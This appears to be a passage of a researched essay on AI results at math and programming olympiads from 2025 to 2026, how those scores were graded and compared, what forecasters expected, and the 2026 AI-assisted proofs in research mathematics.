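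Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 reviews, and on the others the generator usually identified the real faults in its own work. Huang and Yang's pipeline had accepted wrong proofs on most of the 30 problems in Google's test, although it required five successful checks. The difference may come partly from training the verifier and partly from the number of reviews. If a verifier detects a particular flaw only 5% of the time, a proof with that flaw passes five independent checks 77% of the time, but passes 64 only about 4% of the time.

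Shao and colleagues also ran the model on Google's 60 olympiad problems. According to their own experts' grading, it beat the gold-medal Deep Think on the easier half and was competitive on the harder half. The hardest IMO-level problems remained difficult for it.

### A programming contest in September 2025

OpenAI and Google had both said their IMO methods were general, and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) gave them a chance to show this outside mathematics. On September 4, at its World Finals in Baku, 139 university teams had five hours to solve 12 problems, and only fully correct programs counted.

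Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, report that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think solved 10 of the 12 problems. It competed online under the organizers' guidance and started ten minutes after the students. It solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours. The ICPC ranks teams that solve the same number of problems by total time, which adds up the time from the start of the contest to each solution. Gemini's total of 677 minutes would have put it second, and the top four teams won gold medals.

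The ten problems it solved included Problem C, which no university team solved. The task is to open a network of ducts so that liquid fills every reservoir as quickly as possible. Ducts can be partly open, so there are infinitely many possible settings.

A small example shows why this is awkward. Suppose the liquid can leave a station by two ducts. The first sends 80% of its flow to reservoir A and 20% to B, and the second sends 30% to A and 70% to B. With only one duct open, the slower reservoir gets 20% or 30% of the liquid, depending on the duct. Sending 40% through the first duct and 60% through the second gives each reservoir 50%, the best possible result.

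Gemini's program works backward from priorities. If reservoir A has priority *w* and B has 1 − *w*, each unit of liquid is worth 0.8*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*) in the first duct and 0.3*w* + 0.7(1 − *w*) in the second. For fixed priorities there is no need to mix, since the program can just use the more valuable duct. By the minimax theorem, the priorities that make this best value as low as possible also reveal the best flow that the slower reservoir can get:

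$$\min_{0\le w\le 1}\ \max(0.2+0.6w,\ 0.7-0.4w)=0.5$$

The minimum is at *w* = 0.5. In a large network, the program computes the best setting for given priorities with dynamic programming, which builds the answer from smaller parts of the network. The value is a bowl-shaped function of the priorities, so the program can find the minimum quickly by comparing two points and discarding the part of the range that cannot contain it.

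OpenAI did better still, solving all 12 problems. In its account, which Willison quotes, GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model both generated solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. GPT-5 produced 11 of the correct answers, and the experimental model solved the last and hardest problem. No university team solved all 12, since none solved Problem C. GPT-5 had been on sale for four weeks by then, so most of the correct answers came from a model that the public could use, but the model that selected them was not publicly available.

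The contest is a seriously limited test of generality because programs are easy to check by running them, so models could again be trained with verifiable rewards. Google had also trained Gemini by reinforcement learning on some of the hardest available coding problems. During the contest, several copies of the model proposed programs, ran them on tests and revised them based on all the attempts. The result is good evidence that long reasoning and parallel attempts also help in programming, but poor evidence that practice with proofs made the model better at it. As after the IMO, the organizers confirmed the submitted solutions but did not validate the system that produced them.

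### The USAMO a year later

The 2026 USAMO allows a repeat of the comparison that started with scores under 5%, but the available result comes from a different kind of test. LLM Stats' *USAMO 2026* lists a single model, MiniMax M3 from the Chinese company MiniMax, with 36 of 42 points.

| | USAMO 2025, best model | USAMO 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | DeepSeek-R1, May 28 version | MiniMax M3 |
| Points (of 42) | 12.6 | 36 |
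| Share of points | 30% | 86% |
| What the score counts | Average of four single attempts | One proof per problem, chosen by a scaffold from many candidates |
| Graders | Two human judges per proof | Two AI judges; the lower mark counts |
| Who reported it | Independent researchers | The developer |

The AI judges worked from grading schemes written by human experts. A grading scheme alone doesn't guarantee accurate marks, because the model graders that Petrov and colleagues tried in 2025 also had one and still gave far too many points. Taking the lower of two marks is a better safeguard, as long as the two judges don't tend to miss the same errors.

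Lenient marking is nevertheless unlikely to explain the whole rise. The largest overestimate in the 2025 experiment came from o3-mini, which gave QwQ 23.8 points for proofs that the human judges scored at 1.2. If M3's score were inflated by the same 22.6 points, its corrected score would be 13.4, still slightly above the previous year's best. It is less clear how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the scaffold.

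### The 2026 IMO in Shanghai

Students sat the 2026 IMO on July 15 and 16. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) gives medal boundaries of 29 points for gold, 23 for silver and 16 for bronze. The gold cutoff was six points lower than in 2025, which suggests contestants found the exam considerably harder.

The difficulty lay in P3 and P6, as the British team's marks show. The team tied for eighth of 117 countries, and its six members earned nearly every available point on P1, P4 and P5. Five of the six scored 0 or 1 on P3, and five scored 0 or 1 on P6. One member won gold with 29 points, from four complete solutions and one point on P6. In 2025, by contrast, most gold medalists could solve P3, and only P6 was distinctly harder than the rest.

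GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, an AFP report from the week after the exam, says that two Chinese companies, Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote) and Huawei, announced perfect scores. It also says that Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, ran four other systems. In *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, Cline, which makes a coding agent, describes another experiment. The evidence behind these scores varies a good deal.

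| System | Score (of 42) | Who reported it | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | RedNote | IMO organizers |
| Huawei's Celia | 42 | Huawei | No grader named |
| Systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Axiom Math, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | 42 each | Das | No grader named |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | Cline | Blind grading arranged by Cline |

Seven of the 666 students also scored 42. A perfect score has the advantage that its meaning does not depend on the cutoff.

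### How dots-note-3.0 reached 42 points

RedNote is best known for its social media app. In *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, the journalist Richard Chen (2026) describes dots-note-3.0 as the lightest of the three models in the company's dots3 family. The model was still in beta testing, and RedNote said it would release it openly "in the near future".

The fullest account of the method is *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet Synced (机器之心). The system read the original problem files and worked in three stages. It first tried different approaches and wrote several candidate proofs. It then looked for missing conditions, logical jumps and loose steps, and suggested improvements. Finally, it revised the proofs, combined the results of several rounds and, if necessary, sent the new version back for checking.

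This is the same general plan as in Huang and Yang's pipeline and DeepSeekMath-V2. The account omits how RedNote trained the checking stage, how many candidates the system generated and how much computation it used, so another lab could copy the plan but not reproduce the score.

The system used Python to help with its analysis but did not use Lean. 量子位's *小红书大模型IMO满分夺金 创新解法惊艳全场* (2026) says the whole process used only natural language, which is true of the written proofs but omits the programming. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported using no tools on the 2025 exam, so their scores of 35 are not directly comparable with this system's 42. Python can test small cases quickly, although doing so had not been enough for GPT-5 on the 2025 tiling problem.

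The proof of P3 attracted the most praise. The problem is a game in which Xiang Yu cuts pieces of wood and Liu Bang tries to limit the total length he loses. Wang Qiantong, a gold medalist in the China Mathematical Olympiad, told 机器之心 that students usually turn it into a question about whether a graph is connected. The model instead chose pieces whose lengths decrease by multiples and proved by induction that the same upper limit on Liu Bang's loss holds however Xiang Yu cuts. Wang considered this approach more concise.

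RedNote published this proof, so readers can judge it. Nearly the whole British team had failed on P3, so full marks on it are stronger evidence of ability than full marks on the 2025 P3, which was unusually easy.

### The rules for AI entries

According to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, no formal agreements or regulations governed how AI companies took part in 2025. The Express Tribune reported that this was the first year the competition had officially coordinated with some developers.

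GMA News describes more definite conditions for 2026. Companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit their solutions within a set time limit. RedNote said the rules prohibited any human intervention during the test and that the organizers graded the submissions. These rules answer two of the objections Kevin Buzzard had raised the year before, since a company could no longer grade its own proofs or have its staff pick the best one.

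Other objections still apply. RedNote's description includes no limit on computation or on how many attempts a system may make internally, and no explanation of how the ban on human help was enforced. The news report names only companies with perfect scores, so readers can't tell how many others entered and scored lower.

It is unclear whether Huawei's perfect score was graded under these rules. The report attributes the account of official grading to RedNote and says only that Huawei announced a perfect score. RedNote called its result the first perfect score under the official process, and 量子位 counted dots-note-3.0 as the second model with official gold certification, after Google's Gemini. Both statements date from the week of Huawei's announcement, so they do not rule out an official mark for Celia. 0dev's *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score* adds that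 Celia, called Xiaoyi in Chinese, is an agent system that uses the open-source model openPangu 2.0 Pro and runs on Huawei's Ascend chips.

The companies also announced their results quickly. The contest closed on Monday, July 20, and both perfect scores were in the news by Wednesday. In 2025, coordinators had wanted companies to wait a week.

### Public models on the 2026 problems

Das's runs are the most direct evidence of what had changed for outsiders. A year earlier, the best score in MathArena's test of public models was 16 points, using 32 drafts per answer. Das, who worked for none of the four developers, reported 42 points from every system he tried.

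He posted the scores on LinkedIn within about ten days of the exam, so developers had hardly any time to train on the solutions, though a model with web access could still have found them. The grading is a larger source of uncertainty, because a grader without a strict marking scheme can easily miss the flaw in a convincing proof. Axiom Math's prover avoids most of that problem by working in Lean.

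To find the cheapest way to a gold medal, Cline ran eight models on the six problems inside its coding agent and had the proofs graded blind. DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, scored 30 points for 12 cents. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost about 140 times as much, or roughly $17.

The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 cost about 23 cents for one attempt at each of the six USAMO problems and averaged 12.6 points. A later DeepSeek model earned more than twice as many points for about half the price, though on a different exam with different graders.

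Cline has an interest in showing that cheap models work well in its product. The 12-cent run's 30 points were also only one above the gold cutoff, so it would have earned silver if a stricter grader had taken off two points.

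## What the four-month rise says about the pace of progress

Nearly everything about the test changed between the USAMO 2025 result of under 5% and the IMO 2025 result of 83% four months later. The USAMO figure is for public models that wrote a single proof per attempt. The IMO figure is for two unreleased systems that worked for hours and followed several lines of reasoning at once, on different problems and with different graders. Several other results fall between these two and help show which changes mattered.

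### What changed at each step

| Result in 2025 | Share of points | What changed from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six public models, USAMO | 3% | Starting point: single attempts, two blind judges per proof |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, USAMO | 25% | Newer model; same judges, no longer fully blind |
| Deep Think, USAMO | 49% | Experimental mode with more computation and perhaps more training; grader not named |
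| Gemini 2.5 Pro with best-of-32, IMO | 32% | Ordinary model again, with 32 drafts per answer; new exam; two judges per proof |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Huang and Yang's pipeline, IMO | 83% | Repair instead of selection; unstated number of reruns; Huang and Yang judged the proofs |
| Google's advanced Deep Think, IMO | 83% | Further training, a collection of solutions and general hints; unknown computation; IMO coordinators |
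| OpenAI's experimental model, IMO | 83% | Different model, with little disclosed about training or computation; three former medalists as graders |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's USAMO score comes closest to isolating the effect of a better model. Gemini was tested on the same exam as the first six models, with one draft per attempt and the same grading schemes, so most of its 21-point gain must come from the model itself. Google had very probably done most of the training before the exam, so a good part of the "four-month" rise had already happened by March.

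Huang and Yang ran their pipeline with the same model and exam as MathArena, so training can't explain any of the difference between MathArena's 32% and their 83%, though their more generous way of counting successes explains some of it. Between these results and that of Google's own system, the model, the computation, the aids and the graders all changed.

The graders matter less than the other factors, but they still affect the comparison with students. Joseph Myers said in June 2025 that a proper comparison needs the same mark schemes that coordinators use for human scripts, and he didn't know how closely MathArena's schemes resembled the official USAMO ones. By that standard, only Google's 83% is directly comparable with contestants' scores.

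Google's later tests allow a better comparison because they included the 2025 USAMO. The gold-medal Deep Think earned 29 of 42 points on it, or 69%. Scores on this one exam therefore rose from 3% to 69%, or from 25% if Gemini 2.5 Pro is the starting point. The 69% is probably a little high, since solutions had been online for months.

### Better training or more computation

OpenAI's researchers credited reinforcement learning on tasks that no program can check. If they are right, the July systems had an ability that the spring models lacked. Burnham leaned toward the view that the spring models already had the ability but needed more test-time compute to show it. In his August article for Epoch AI, he estimated that MathArena's bracket used 10 to 100 times as much computation as a single attempt, and he thought ordinary scaling of this kind "gets much of the way to gold". He cited Huang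 and Yang's claim as support for this view, but noted that nobody had preregistered or independently verified it.

A latent ability could be very rare and still produce a gold medal. Suppose each draft is correct with probability *p* and the system always recognizes a correct draft when it has one. To reach the 87% chance per problem that makes five solutions an even bet, it needs a number of drafts *n* that satisfies

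$$1-(1-p)^n = 0.87$$

If *p* is 5%, this takes about 40 drafts. If *p* is 1%, it takes about 200, which is well within a large company's means.

It is generous to assume that the system always recognizes a correct draft. Huang and Yang's pipeline accepted many wrong proofs in Google's test, so with that judge, 200 drafts might mostly have created more opportunities to accept a wrong proof. If the grading ability that Sheryl Hsu credited for OpenAI's result also helped the model choose between its own drafts, then the two explanations overlap, because training a better judge makes the extra computation useful.

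Google's 30 harder proof problems give the best available measurement. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 17.6% on them without scaffolding, and the gold-medal Deep Think scored 65.7%. Dang and colleagues' 2026 scaffold raised the same Gemini 2.5 Pro to 55% with no further training. If their marking was as strict as Google's, better use of computation closed more than three quarters of the gap, which is good evidence that the older model already had much of the required ability. It doesn't show that Google closed the gap the same way, since training and scaffolding can produce similar scores by different methods.

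Latent ability doesn't explain some failures well. According to Epoch AI's preview of the contest, Burnham ran o4-mini 100 times on the snail problem from the 2024 IMO, and it never solved it. A model with a 3% chance of success per attempt would fail all 100 times only about 5% of the time, so o4-mini's true rate was probably below 3% and may have been zero. Burnham also tried dozens of times to get the first step of USAMO P2 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, without success. Deep Think solved that problem in May. More drafts might eventually have produced the missing step, but a change in training is a simpler explanation for Deep Think's success.

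DeepSeekMath-V2 doesn't separate the two explanations either, since its five IMO solutions came from training on marked proofs combined with a very large search.

People also disagreed about what a training breakthrough would imply. One contributor to *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* had expected this performance from applying more reinforcement learning to bigger models, and thought it a bad sign for AI progress that OpenAI had needed a new idea. The contributor also suggested that the model might have learned something like an internal proof checker. Proofs can in principle be translated into a formal language and verified, so this skill might not carry over to work that lacks a comparable standard. That is a reasonable doubt about whether the skill generalizes, but it doesn't change the fact that the model's proofs improved. The inference about slow progress is weaker, because a company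 that finds new methods quickly can progress as fast as one that only scales up old ones.

### How much the problems helped

The third explanation is that the exam was easy. Five of the six problems had difficulty ratings of 25 or below, and a participant in the same forum thread estimated from past contests that the chance of a Problem 3 this easy was only 8%.

The gold-medal Deep Think averaged 61% on Google's three newly written exams. If that was its normal level, favorable problems and luck added about 22 percentage points to its IMO score in July 2025, or roughly nine of the 42 points. The problem set may well explain why it won gold rather than a lesser medal, but not most of the gap between its score and the spring scores.

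It also can't explain the 2026 result. RedNote's system received full marks on an exam that students found hard. That system was a year newer and could run Python, so its score doesn't show how the 2025 systems would have done on the same problems.

A moderately sized experiment could separate all three explanations:

1. Run the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro and the gold-medal system with the same computing budgets, from one draft up to several thousand.
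2. Use several exams that neither has seen, and the same blind graders throughout.
3. Have the graders also mark a sample of the drafts that each system rejected.

If the two models scored about the same at high computing budgets, computation would be the main explanation for the rise. If the older model leveled off far below the newer one, training must have added something that generating more drafts could not. Much lower scores for both models on the other exams would suggest that the choice of problems explained the rise. The rejected drafts would show whether the newer system wrote better proofs or was only better at choosing them. Google DeepMind published AlphaProof's scores at a range of budgets, but neither company released such figures with its July 2025 result.

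### What forecasters had expected

Burnham made the most specific predictions. In Epoch AI's preview, he gave a 60% chance that at least one language model, most likely Deep Think, would solve three problems, earning bronze or silver. He gave a 5% chance that one would produce a creative solution or solve P3 or P6, and wrote that he would be surprised to see either so soon.

The event to which Burnham had given a 5% chance happened, as he had worded it, and not only in the secret systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which anyone could use, solved P3 in one of MathArena's runs. Burnham had chosen P3 as a stand-in for great difficulty, but the 2025 P3 was only of medium difficulty. His underlying doubt about creativity held up better than his 5% estimate. He said afterward that he was pretty happy with his predictions but had not expected language models to improve at proofs so soon.

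Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, were less steady. According to participants in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, they had once put the chance of an AI gold medal at about 85%. It was about 40% just before OpenAI's announcement. One participant thought it had fallen because the year was running out. Another noted that many forecasts had not distinguished a system with a major formal component, such as AlphaProof, from a language model working in ordinary prose. Some of the earlier confidence may therefore have been in AlphaProof, about which Google had announced nothing since 2024. In a much smaller market, *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, traders gave a model that was already public a 12% chance of gold. The rules accepted an equivalent performance after the problems came out, so by Huang and Yang's own count, a public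 model met them.

Longer-range forecasts mostly underestimated the pace of progress. In early 2022, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, put the chance of an AI gold medal by 2025 below 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, put it above 16%. Christiano also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4%, and no system solved it in 2025.

Alexander Wei's miss was larger. In 2021, his doctoral adviser, Jacob Steinhardt, had him forecast the state of AI mathematics in July 2025. Wei predicted 30% on MATH, a set of competition problems with short answers, and thought everyone else was too optimistic. In July 2025, he announced an AI's gold-medal score at the IMO. His forecast shows how badly someone close to the subject could underestimate four years of progress, but it is little evidence about forecasters in general, because people tend to retell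 the most spectacular failures.

### Minutes of human work, and one extra point

Wei offered his own measure of the pace. He arranged four tests by the time a top human needs per problem:

| Test | Approximate time per problem |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 0.1 minutes |
| MATH | 1 minute |
| AIME | 10 minutes |
| IMO | 100 minutes |

The last two figures are close to the time the exams allow. The AIME allows three hours for 15 questions, or 12 minutes each, and the IMO allows 90 minutes per problem. But people can solve problems in less time than they are given. Chen had a full solution to the 2025 P3 within an hour, and strong contestants finish an easy P1 much faster. Human time is also a poor guide to how hard a problem is for a model, since the public models did far worse on P1 than on P3.

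The list has no dates or scores, so it shows the order of difficulty but not the speed of progress. That speed depends heavily on the starting point. Hsu counted about 15 months from GPT-4o's 12% on the AIME to IMO gold, which makes one tenfold step. But 12% on the AIME and 83% on the IMO are not equivalent achievements. The public o3-mini scored 86.7% on the 2025 AIME in its high setting, and OpenAI's experimental model scored 83% on the IMO about five months after that exam.

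A year of full-time research is about 2,000 hours, or 120,000 minutes, roughly three tenfold steps beyond the IMO. Models would have reached that length in the spring of 2029 at 15 months per step, or around the end of 2026 at five or six months per step. The second estimate looks good in hindsight, but it extrapolates three steps from one, and nobody reading Wei's post in July 2025 had a strong reason to prefer it.

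Kevin Buzzard was much less impressed by the year's progress, observing that it amounted to one point relative to the gold cutoff. AlphaProof missed the cutoff by one point in 2024, and the 2025 systems scored exactly the 2025 cutoff. His arithmetic is right, and it is a fair answer to anyone who treats the medal itself as the breakthrough. But it leaves out too much to be a good measure of progress, because the 2025 systems worked without the extra days and human translators that AlphaProof had.

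By the same measure, progress would seem to have sped up sharply in 2026, when RedNote's 42 points were 13 above the cutoff. In raw points, the best reported scores in the three years were 28, 35 and 42, a steady gain of one problem a year. These figures are weak evidence about the pace of progress, because the cutoff depends on how the students do and a six-problem test can't measure further improvement once a system solves every problem.

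### What followed in research mathematics

The cautious mathematicians of July 2025 mostly thought that research was different from olympiad problems. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not". He wrote that contestants spend an average of 1.5 hours on a problem, while good research takes months or years. He listed obstacles such as long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data, but said some or all of them might be solved soon. Scientific American similarly contrasted the nine hours of the exam with the nine years a research problem can take. Buzzard recalled arriving at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal and being unable to help the research mathematicians there.

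The proof that Litt had in mind came 16 months later, on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the nontrivial zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, and it governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof are correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it.

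AI produced a run of mathematical results in 2026. De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* lists an AI disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős in May and OpenAI's proof of the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics in September. On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds more results; *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, counts 372 papers. One of the results was a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which Tim Santens wrote he had thought of as "complete science fiction" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026).

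In his article with Ernest Davis on the gold medals, Marcus called it "pure fantasy" when Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted AI-based "world-class mathematicians" within a year. Marcus could still have defended that view in early 2026, but it was hard to maintain after the Erdős result in May. By the autumn, Schmidt's date looked a few months early at worst. Hsu had written that she wouldn't be surprised if models were deriving new theorems within a year, and her prediction held up better.

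Litt's answer is harder to fault, because he was talking about what anyone could see at the time, and even much later forecasters did not see that an AI proof was near. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that forecasters on Metaculus still expected an AI proof around 2035 just before it came, and in the 2040s as recently as July. The perfect IMO scores came that same month, and they had evidently not persuaded forecasters that a proof was close. Mowshowitz cautions that many forecasters don't update their numbers continuously, so the true expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. Aaronson, however, recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that someone asked him the night before the announcement whether an AI proof was still several years away, and he advised against being sure of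 such things.

The timing supports the view that people who saw the 2025 olympiad scores as an early sign of research ability were closer to the truth than those who saw only results from a school contest. But one sequence of events can't show that olympiad skill led to research skill. The same companies were adding computation, data and new training methods throughout, and those could have improved each skill separately.

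Olympiad success is only loosely linked to research success among people too. According to Epoch AI, at least a third of the winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, had won IMO medals, so a majority may not have. Research mathematicians can also do poorly at olympiads. Gadgil (2025), in *AI for Mathematics*, remarked that Gemini 2.5 Pro's 31% on the IMO, which MathArena had headlined "Not Even Bronze", put it ahead of him and perhaps most working mathematicians.

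By 2026, olympiad scores also no longer separated strong systems from weak ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash reached gold level for 12 cents. The Riemann proof took months of repeated work by an expert with Claude, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarized in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Alpöge wrote that he had guided the work to the right setting before Claude far outpaced him, so some of the long-term planning that Litt considered an obstacle came from a person. The same report contrasts this with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Those results are closer to olympiad conditions and are better evidence that models had become able to work on research problems alone.

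A company that releases its model's solutions to open problems can leave out the problems the model failed to solve. At the IMO, by contrast, the organizers choose six problems, and every system faces the same ones. The Riemann hypothesis is a partial exception because, as Yudkowsky argued in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, it was the open problem people had most often named in advance as the one to watch.

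The olympiad also required proofs that could persuade a human reader, a quality the Riemann proof lacks. Critics said in 2025 that OpenAI's clipped proofs made this difficult. Alpöge released no readable paper, explaining that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must give people understanding and that AI proofs like this one do not. Their objection concerns what mathematicians should value. It doesn't make the forecasts right, because Litt and the others had asked whether an AI could find such a proof, and it could.
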